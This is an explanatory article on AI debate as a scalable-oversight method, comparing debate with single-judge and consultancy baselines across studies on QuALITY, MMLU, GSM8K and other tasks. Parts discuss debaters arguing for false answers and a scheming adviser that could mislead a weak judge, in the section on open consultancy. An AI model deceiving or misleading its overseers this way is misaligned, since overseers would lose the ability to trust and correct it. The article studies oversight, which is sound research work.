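# Measuring what AI debate adds: single-shot and consultancy baselines in scalable-oversight experiments

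## Debate experiments and what uplift means

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue, usually for opposing answers to one question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Since 2018 researchers have staged debates about handwritten digits, short stories, mathematics, computer programs and scientific discoveries. Their results differ on how much debate helps the judge, partly because some experiments compare it with a judge working alone and others with a judge who hears a single adviser.

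Debate addresses a weakness in the usual way of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This requires raters who can tell a true answer from a false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that when raters can't do this, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

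For example, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Software can check the proofs written in the formal language Lean, but no such software exists for a long report on public policy, an example from Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

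### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both improve by playing many games against each other. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

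Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument the players chose, not a full list of considerations for and against each place. If both players are strong, how that line ends is evidence about all the arguments they left out, much as one game of Go between professionals is evidence about which opening move was better.

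Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem demands. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge alone can settle the questions in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the pair can settle the questions in NP. With two opposing agents who play optimally over polynomially many turns, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the honest side wins when

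∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

that is, when Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to question q. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a debate. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below some enormous number, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after as many steps as the enormous number has binary digits, they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, without having been shown the whole count.

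Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only", and the theorem does not predict how well real debates go. It assumes players with unlimited computing power who never miss the best move. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the honest player in the original scheme may have to simulate exponentially many steps, which no real model can do. They designed protocols in which the honest side wins with polynomial effort even against an opponent with unlimited computation, provided the reasoning can be written out in steps that a careful person could check. That relaxes one assumption, but the theory still assumes a judge who never misreads the final statement, whereas people tend to weigh an argument by what they already believe. Honesty under perfect play also does not guarantee honesty under nearly perfect play.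 Irving and colleagues hoped it would carry over, but said this hope was far from a solid argument.

Most experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions because they prompt existing models to debate without first training them against the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), whose own experiments did the same, observed in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theorem's guarantees apply to debaters that have finished this training. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much a judge gains from models that haven't.

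### One round, from question to verdict

The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023 illustrate a typical round. The judge reads a question about a short story they have not read, along with two possible answers, one of them right. Before the debate, the judge writes down a probability for each answer. Two debaters, who have the full text, receive one answer each at random and write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each turn can be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of direct quotation from the story, which the software highlights so that the judge knows it is genuine.

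The judge then comments, asks questions, updates the two probabilities and chooses whether to pay for another round. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities are the verdict. Michael and colleagues scored judges by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who ends with 90% on the wrong answer about −3.4, so that bluffing does not pay. The penalty on t keeps the judge from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story. On average the human debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the text.

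In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. The two sides wrote simultaneously for three rounds, and the whole transcript was limited to 900 words. Model judges were prone to favour one position on the page, so they ruled on each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

### What the judge lacks

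An experimenter needs questions that the judge cannot reliably answer but someone else can, so that the verdict can be scored against a trusted answer. The usual approach, called sandwiching, is to choose a judge who knows less than an expert and test whether the protocol brings the judge closer to the expert's level.

An information gap handicaps the judge by hiding a text that the debaters can read. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, when few systems outperformed people at anything suitable for debate; they described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Many later studies take their texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Its 6,737 questions each have four options and were written by people who had read the whole passage. Pang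 and colleagues also gave five people 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the passage or search it for a keyword. The questions that most of these readers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the total. Majority votes of readers with unlimited time were right on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

For their debates, Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only hard questions about fiction, mostly old science fiction, and cut the four options to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are invented, it is easy to verify that the judge doesn't already know the answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael et al. collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

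In experiments with a capability gap, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is a weaker reasoner. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this gap directly by having the debater and judge each solve the problems alone. On the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater solved 62.5% and Gemini 3 Flash as judge solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller for one of the pairs tested on programming, where the debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before lay people and lower-ranked models. They relied on general benchmark rankings to establish the gap, which they acknowledged is a limited measure.

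The choice between hiding the text and using a weaker judge affects what a good result means. A judge who cannot see the story may improve simply because the debaters quote it. Elasky and colleagues noted that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Kenton and colleagues similarly objected to hidden text because future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic and much else, not only in access to documents. Using a judge weaker than the debaters comes closer to that situation, but when the judge is a model, the gap is still only a proxy for the one between people and future systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with feedback from AI judges, acknowledges that a weaker model supervising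 a stronger one differs in important ways from people supervising superhuman AI. The analogy may be closer if developers come to use each generation of models to judge the next.

### Uplift over a control

Whatever the handicap, a judge's accuracy after debate mixes what the debate contributed with what the judge would have got right anyway. Carro and colleagues make this the reason for recording judges' beliefs beforehand: without them, accuracy after a debate may reflect knowledge that the judge already had. The remedy is to subtract. For a control condition c, on the same questions and with the same kind of judge,

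U(c) = score(debate) − score(c)

is the uplift of debate over c. The score is most often accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the judge chose correctly, and uplift is then in percentage points. It has no single value for an experiment, because each control gives its own.

Take an invented study with 200 two-option questions. After debate the judge is right on 150 of them, or 75%. Answering alone, the same judge is right on 152, or 76%. With one adviser, whom the experimenters make argue for the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right on 130, or 65%. Then

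U(one adviser) = 75 − 65 = +10 points

U(alone) = 75 − 76 = −1 point

The single adviser lowered the judge's score by 11 points from its unaided level, and debate recovered 10 of them. Debate therefore looks helpful compared with the single adviser and useless compared with the unaided judge, and both comparisons are correct. Someone free to ignore AI advice would skip the debate and let the judge answer alone. The comparison with the single adviser still matters to anyone who cannot ignore AI advice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as users do every day, is already in the position of a judge with a single adviser.

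The experiments use six main controls:

- In direct answering, the judge answers the question alone.
- In the answer-only control, the judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, with no argument for or against it.
- In assigned consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer that the experimenter picked, which is wrong half the time.
- In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.
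- In double consultancy, the judge reads two advisers, usually for opposing answers, who never see each other's arguments.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores each side's adviser separately and the experimenter compares the two scores.

### The digit-image experiment

Irving and colleagues reported the first measured uplift from debate in the paper that proposed it. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave the judge far less information than the players. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its nonzero pixels, picked at random. The two players saw the whole image, and one had to be honest while the other had to lie. Each announced a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits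 it rated more likely. The players chose their moves with a search program that could consult the judge at will, which brought play much closer to optimal than in any debate in words.

Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The judge chose the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar won if that choice was wrong.

| Revealed pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | After debate, liar commits | Uplift | After debate, no commitment | Uplift |
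|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | +37.0 | 59.7% | +11.5 |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | +29.5 | 74.4% | +15.0 |

The larger figures come from a comparison that changes both the judge's options and the source of the pixels. The judge alone names one of ten digits from random pixels, while the judge after debate picks between two digits from pixels the players selected. Having only two options helps the judge less than it seems to, because the search tried all nine possible lies for each image and the liar won if any of them worked. Still, the version without commitment is the closer match to the control, because the judge's task stays the same and only the source of the pixels differs. In that comparison, the uplift is about a third as large with four pixels and about half as large with six. Turn order also mattered, as the honest player in the four-pixel game without commitment won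 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second.

Irving and colleagues used only random pixels as a control. They did not test a judge who sees pixels chosen by a single player who is honest on some images and lies on others, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the benefit comes from having an opponent and how much from having anyone who knows the picture choose what to reveal.

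## The judge without arguments: single-shot controls

Direct answering and the answer-only control are single-shot controls, in which the judge gives one verdict without reading any argument. Papers often also report one score for a judge who can read the hidden text and another for the strong debater model answering alone. The names overlap, so "direct QA" can mean either the judge's unaided score or the debater's.

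| Reference point | Who answers | What they see | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Judge | The question, with the options if there are any | Direct QA, naive judge, QA without article |
| Answer-only control | Judge | The problem and one proposed answer | Opening-only consultancy |
| Full-text ceiling | Judge | The question, the options and the hidden text | Expert judge, QA with article |
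| Strong model's own answer | Debater model | Whatever the debaters can see | Debater direct QA |

### What the two controls remove

Subtracting the judge's unaided score removes the effect of lucky guesses as well as prior knowledge. Lucky guesses matter a lot when there are only two options. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, the score a person would expect from knowing a fifth of the answers and guessing the rest at random. The model judges scored 48%, which is about chance.

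Khan and colleagues included this control partly to detect contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test material. Many QuALITY stories are freely available from Project Gutenberg, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data probably included them. A judge model that can recall a story will do well with or without a debate, so subtracting the control's accuracy from the debate accuracy removes most of that advantage. Some may remain, because a quotation in the debate could trigger recall when the question alone did not.

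Direct answering is a poorer comparison when the question has no answer options. In the programming and puzzle experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a judge working alone has to write a program or fill in a grid. After a debate, it only has to say whether someone else's solution is right, which is a different and often easier task. A judge that approved all the debater's solutions to the visual puzzles without reading them would be right as often as the debater, 62.5% of the time. Since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% alone, that would count as a 50-point uplift over direct answering.

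The answer-only control avoids this mistake. A judge that approves everything scores the same with and without a debate, so its uplift is zero. The control also excludes from the uplift what a judge can learn from the solution alone. For example, someone who could not have written a program may still be able to trace it on a sample input and see it fail. Elasky and colleagues describe this condition as the closest match to the usual practice of having a model grade an answer, and they use direct answering only to measure how hard the tasks are.

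On two-option questions, the two controls are nearly the same. A judge working alone already sees both candidate answers, so an answer-only control would add only the information about which option the strong model picked.

### The full text and the strong model's own answer

In experiments with an information gap, a judge who can read the hidden text provides a ceiling. Debate usually scores below it, and the difference is the accuracy lost because the judge had to rely on debaters instead of reading the text. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge model they tested, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself.

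The ceiling is normally below 100% because some questions are flawed. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate the official answers, and the debaters considered 10% arguable and another 3% wrong to some degree. Counting an arguable answer as half right, the researchers estimated that a perfectly informed judge would reach about 92.5%. When the judge is handicapped by a capability gap instead of hidden text, there is no text to reveal, so this kind of ceiling doesn't exist.

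The fourth score is the debater model's accuracy when it answers the questions directly. Kenton and colleagues' debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, was right on 88% of questions that came with an article, 84% of text questions without an article, and 71% of questions with images. If the judge and the debaters are copies of one model, as in some experiments, this score is the same as the full-text ceiling.

The strong model can be more accurate on its own than the judge is after a debate, because the model may know the answer but fail to convince the judge. When experimenters assign the sides, one copy of the model must argue against the answer it would have given, and sometimes it wins. The side with the right answer can also argue badly. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, 46% of wrong verdicts involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence, and 38% involved a judge who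 missed a clear argument (one verdict could have several causes).

We know the strong model is right 84% of the time only because the experimenters had an answer key. An overseer who needs debate has no key, and a good record on checkable questions does not guarantee honest answers to the others, so skipping the debate and accepting the model's answer is risky. Accepting every answer would also be useless for training, since the model would receive the same reward whether it was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues raise this as the risk that a protocol will amplify a model's existing mistakes.

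An overseer may prefer a judge with lower accuracy. In an invented set of 100 two-option questions, the strong model gets 84 right. A judge who always agrees with it also scores 84 but catches none of its 16 errors. A judge who hears debates might correct 10 of those errors but wrongly overrule 16 right answers, scoring 84 − 16 + 10 = 78. Whether catching the 10 errors is worth 16 false alarms depends on how much harm an uncaught error would do.

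### The share of the gap recovered

An uplift of 10 points means more if the most the judge could have gained was 12 than if it was 45. The share of the gap recovered takes account of this:

R = (debate − judge alone) / (ceiling − judge alone)

R is 0 if debate adds nothing to the judge's unaided score and 1 if the judge does as well as one who has read the text. For the model judges of Khan and colleagues, who scored 48% alone, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% with the full text,

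R = (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

The human judges in the same study went from 60% to 88%, almost the same uplift. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had the full text, so they took their ceiling of 89% from Pang and colleagues' readers, who had unlimited time. This gives R = 28/29, or 97%. However, Khan and colleagues kept only the questions on which all those readers agreed, and they expected the true ceiling to be higher. If it were 95%, R would fall to 80%.

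Michael and colleagues did not test judges answering alone, but their judges mostly started close to 50%. If 50% is the unaided score and 92.5% is the ceiling, the judges' 84% accuracy after human debates recovers 34 of the 42.5 points between them, which is also 80%.

R becomes unreliable when the judge scores almost as well alone as with the text. Suppose a judge scores 88% alone and 92% with the text. A debate score of 91% then gives R = 75%, and a debate score of 87% gives R = −25%. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two points, and a change of that size in the debate score moves R by 50 percentage points. This could happen with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles. Kenton and colleagues used it and noted that a judge may not need the article to answer. R is safe to interpret only alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

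### Two null results from 2022

Two early experiments with human judges found no benefit from arguments. Both gave the judge some time with the passage, so their controls fall between direct answering and the full-text ceiling.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for answers to questions about them. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters and picked one to three supporting snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters long. The two writers did not respond to each other, and they did not learn which answer was correct until afterwards. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents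 if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowd workers who had passed a reading test. Three workers judged each question in each of three conditions: the passage only, the passage with snippets, and the passage with snippets and arguments. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the whole passage and any snippets or arguments, plus 30 seconds to settle on an answer. Workers rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question twice.

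Judges did best with the snippets and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues give percentages according to how they had chosen the wrong answer, which either had fooled readers in a hurry, or had struck readers of the full story as the most tempting, or both:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
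| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Adding both snippets and arguments to the passage raised accuracy by 1.0 to 5.2 points, but adding arguments to the passage and snippets lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The improvement over the passage alone therefore came from the snippets the writers chose, with no measurable benefit from their arguments.

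In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had distrusted and disregarded them, either at first or after being misled. The two groups were about equally accurate. Judges also responded to superficial features. Each additional snippet raised the rate at which they chose an answer by 4.2 points, and every ten extra words of argument raised it by 1.2 points.

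Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they were independent of each other, so the judge was not told what was wrong with either. Their next experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added rebuttals. New freelancers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) read the stories and the existing arguments and wrote counter-arguments, again with larger bonuses for defending wrong answers. The researchers checked a sample and found that 90% of the rebuttals supporting right answers and 85% of those supporting wrong ones clearly responded to the argument they opposed.

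Parrish and colleagues selected their judges more carefully this time, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, with access to the passage. They gave a first verdict after the opening arguments and a second after the counter-arguments, while judges in the control condition saw the passage and snippets but no arguments. Everyone answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the payments made it worth abstaining unless a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been overconfident.

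| Threshold and verdict | Without arguments: right / wrong / abstained | With arguments: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% sure, first | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 |
| 60% sure, second | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| 75% sure, first | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 |
| 75% sure, second | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

In every row, the percentage of right answers was 2.0 to 2.7 points lower with arguments than without. Excluding abstentions, judges at the lower threshold were right on 81% of their second verdicts without arguments and 78% with them; at the higher threshold, both figures were 83%. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction, but it found no sign of a large benefit.

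### Explanations for the null results

Poor writing is an unlikely cause. Parrish and colleagues had raters score a sample of arguments from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the rater could not think of a better one, and every type of argument averaged above 7. The researchers were more inclined to blame the questions. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer.

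After getting better results with human debaters, Michael and colleagues proposed three other explanations for the weaker 2022 results: the debates were too short, the judges could not ask questions, and the judges could skim the passage. Their experiment changed all three conditions at once, used mostly competitive debaters, and compared debate with a single adviser rather than an unaided judge, so its success cannot show which change mattered.

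Michael and colleagues' argument about length concerns incentives as much as the amount of text. If a debate can always go on for another round, a debater who lies has to expect a reply. The errors in their debates are consistent with this, as the judge had stopped after a single round in 25% of the wrong verdicts. Yet several experiments that directly varied the number of rounds found no effect, including the 2022 test of counter-arguments. Kenton and colleagues cut debates between models from three rounds to one without a significant change in accuracy, and noted that Khan and colleagues had found the same on QuALITY. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate whether a trained model debated for one turn or two. But all these debates had a length fixed in advance, so they did not test the open-ended threat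 of a reply that Michael and colleagues had in mind.

Questions from the judge have also made little difference. Khan and colleagues ran an interactive version of debate in which the judge could comment after each round, and Kenton and colleagues report that it was no better than the standard version for either human or model judges. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test with one model. The only evidence to the contrary is an informal observation by Michael and colleagues, who found in pilot debates among themselves that judges who could not intervene were sometimes left with basic confusions.

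The remaining explanation is the judge's access to the passage. A judge who can search a story for 90 seconds may learn as much as two short arguments would convey. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds and saw almost no difference, but even 60 seconds leaves time to skim. The better results came from experiments that hid the story completely, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A proper test would show the same debates to judges with and without access to the passage, and neither Parrish and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues did this.

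The choice of control probably contributed as well. In the 2022 experiments, judges in the strongest control condition had the snippets that the writers had selected, so the comparison measured only what the prose added. Khan and colleagues compared debate with a judge who worked alone and had no quotations, so the uplift included everything the debaters revealed about the story. Since snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points even for judges who could open the passage, part of the disagreement between the null results and the later successes may come from whether the control judges saw the selected evidence.

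## Debate against both controls, with assigned and chosen answers

Khan and colleagues found that debate beat both assigned consultancy and the judge working alone on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, and hid a text from the judge in only three of them. Their study was the main early test of debate against both controls on the same questions. They drew 128 questions from each set and made about five million calls to language models.

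### Nine question sets and four judges

| Family | Question sets | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ; GPQA with an expert's explanation | The question, two options, and whatever the debaters quote |
| Text, nothing hidden | MMLU (school and college subjects); TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); GSM8K (grade-school mathematics); GPQA (very hard science questions) | Everything the debaters see |
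| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Everything the debaters see |

Every question needed exactly two options, one for each debater. For multiple-choice sets, the researchers generally kept the right answer and picked one wrong answer at random. BoolQ needed no change. GSM8K has no options, so they had a model write 32 short programs for each problem, ran them, and kept one that produced the right number and one that did not. For PrOntoQA, they took the correct chain of reasoning and made a false copy by swapping "is" and "is not". GPQA appears in two families so that the researchers could test the same kind of question with and without a hidden text. In the hidden-text version, the debaters read an expert's explanation of the right answer, and one of them has to quote from it in support of the wrong answer.

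Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 can process images, so it was the only judge for the picture questions. Debates ran for three rounds, with both sides writing at once and a limit of 150 words per turn. For each turn, the debater model wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive, though writing only one draft made no substantial difference to the judge's accuracy.

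In assigned consultancy, the judge questioned the adviser between rounds. Kenton and colleagues ran each test question twice, once with the adviser defending the right answer and once the wrong one. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores exactly 50%, however good the adviser is, and a judge who ignores the adviser scores the same as when working alone.

### Results by family

Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three families. The evidence is thinnest for the picture questions: the main text of the paper calls consultancy significantly worse there, but a note in its appendix makes an exception of this family when it reports low p-values. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good.)

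The comparison with direct answering is less favourable to debate:

| Judge | Hidden text | Text, nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse than alone | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

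With a hidden text, three of the four judges gained from debate. Without one, only GPT-3.5 did, and its result barely passes the usual 5% threshold. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, at least one test would still pass that threshold by luck about 19% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues put little weight on the results from the weakest and strongest judges. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judges a question with nothing hidden from it, it is as capable as the debaters, so the result is weak evidence about overseeing a stronger model. They thought the two judges in between were the best guide, and with those judges debate had a small benefit or none.

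They also suspected that their judges lacked practice. Developers tune language models to answer questions, which is how most benchmarks test them, but rarely tune them to judge debates. Some training as a judge might therefore raise the debate score. Including up to six worked examples in the prompt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The researchers guessed that weaker judges that wrote out their own reasoning then disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

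Developers had trained all the debaters partly to be honest, which could have affected the results in the opposite direction by handicapping whichever one had to defend a false answer. If so, the judge would find it harder to see through a debater that lies willingly.

### Why hiding a text favours debate

Quotations can help a judge who cannot see the text, even if the judge does not follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that verified quotations seemed to provide most of the benefit to judges in earlier QuALITY experiments, since judges who saw only the quotations did better than those who also saw the arguments.

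When the judge can see all the information the debaters see, debate can offer it only reasoning. The judge has to check that reasoning even though it reasons less well than the debaters. Debate also has more room to lower the judge's accuracy, because the judge already gets many questions right and one debater always argues against the right answer.

A little algebra shows how much the starting point matters. Let a be the share of questions the judge gets right alone, f the share of its errors that debate corrects, and g the share of its right answers that debate spoils. Then

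U(alone) = (1 − a)f − ag

Suppose debate corrects half of the judge's wrong answers and overturns a tenth of the right ones. A judge who starts at 50% accuracy gains 25 points and loses 5, for an uplift of 20. A judge who starts at 80% gains 10 points and loses 8, for an uplift of 2. At 90% the uplift is −4, even though the debates are equally good in all three cases. In practice, debate would probably correct a smaller share of errors as the judge's starting accuracy rises, because the questions that a good judge still gets wrong are the hard ones. That would shrink the uplift further.

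Some of the failures came from the judge's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, ruled for the wrong side even though nothing was hidden from it. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case.

The other 12 came from TruthfulQA and had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen the reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the dishonest debater led the judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made another logical error, and the last required checking facts outside the debate. The six ambiguous cases resemble the questions of interpretation that Parrish and colleagues blamed for their null results in 2022.

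### More persuasive debaters and a smaller replication

If training rewards debaters for winning, they will become more persuasive, so it matters whether the judge then becomes more or less accurate. As an easier substitute for training, Kenton and colleagues compared debaters of different strength: the four models, plus Gemini Pro 1.5 selecting from four drafts. These five argued against one another using only opening statements, and each received an Elo rating, which is used in chess to estimate strength from wins and losses.

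When a text was hidden from the judge, debates between higher-rated models led to modestly more accurate verdicts. On questions with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings differed less and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Every debater did better when arguing for the right answer. There was some sign that this advantage grows as debaters get stronger, as supporters of debate would hope, but only on the hidden-text questions.

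A separate, smaller experiment on GSM8K problems produced much the same results. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers, each with a false proof, to make two-option questions. Four judges (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) answered alone, after assigned consultancy, and after a one-turn debate. The debaters were seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debate gave no consistent gain over the judge working alone and only a slight one over consultancy, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

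The replication used 100 questions, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of more than four points, and a small benefit could go unnoticed. In some pairings, such as Llama 2 7B debating before GPT-4o, the debaters lacked their intended capability advantage over the judge. The researchers also found signs that judges favour themselves or related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama 2 model. Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar, as both of their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest.

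### Letting the adviser choose

Assigned consultancy is the only baseline that debate beats in every family. Kenton and colleagues called it a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. People who wanted help with a question would not choose at random which answer their adviser must defend.

In the Alignment Forum post *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own answer, as a stronger control. Assigned and open consultancy both train an adviser model whose honesty is in doubt, using a weaker judge that the overseer trusts. The adviser presents an answer with a justification, and its reward is the probability the judge assigns to that answer being right. After training, the user of open consultancy accepts the adviser's chosen answer without a further verdict from the judge.

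It may seem reckless to accept the word of a model that might be scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while it pursues aims of its own. Roger argued that training removes much of the danger. Let c_c be how convincing the expert's best case for the correct answer is, and c_i the same for the incorrect answer. If

c_c > c_i

then an expert trained to be as convincing as possible will argue for the correct answer, whatever its private aims. Assigned consultancy can do better than chance only under the same condition. When the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming expert can choose the wrong answer every time, while a judge in assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. But on such questions an overseer who knew this could toss a coin and do equally well.

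Open consultancy can even outperform debate when the judge is erratic. In one of Roger's toy models, the convincingness of the correct answer varies at random around ε and that of the incorrect answer around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. The expert cannot predict the variation. Debate compares one draw of each, so the correct side wins with probability

P = Φ(√2 · ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is about 56%. An expert that has learned from many rewards knows only that the correct answer does better on average, so it argues for the correct answer every time and open consultancy is right on 100% of questions. The random variation spoils individual verdicts in a debate but averages out over the expert's training.

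Letting the expert choose its answer also helps on questions that take a long calculation. An expert assigned an answer has no reason to do the calculation openly, because half the time the result would contradict its side, whereas an expert that can choose can calculate first and then argue for the result. Roger estimated a 70% probability that, after training, open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

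Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 debate study on QuALITY, disagreed in a comment under *Open consultancy*. He argued that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. He could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other. When the judge hears only one adviser, c_c may not exceed c_i, and in that case an expert that picks its own answer can mislead the judge at every opportunity. Khan also rejected the toy model's assumption that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change the strength of either, because the interaction between them is the point of debate.

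Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, particularly if they gain little from reasoning aloud. He considered it an open empirical question when, and on which tasks, the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

### When the adviser is right and when it is wrong

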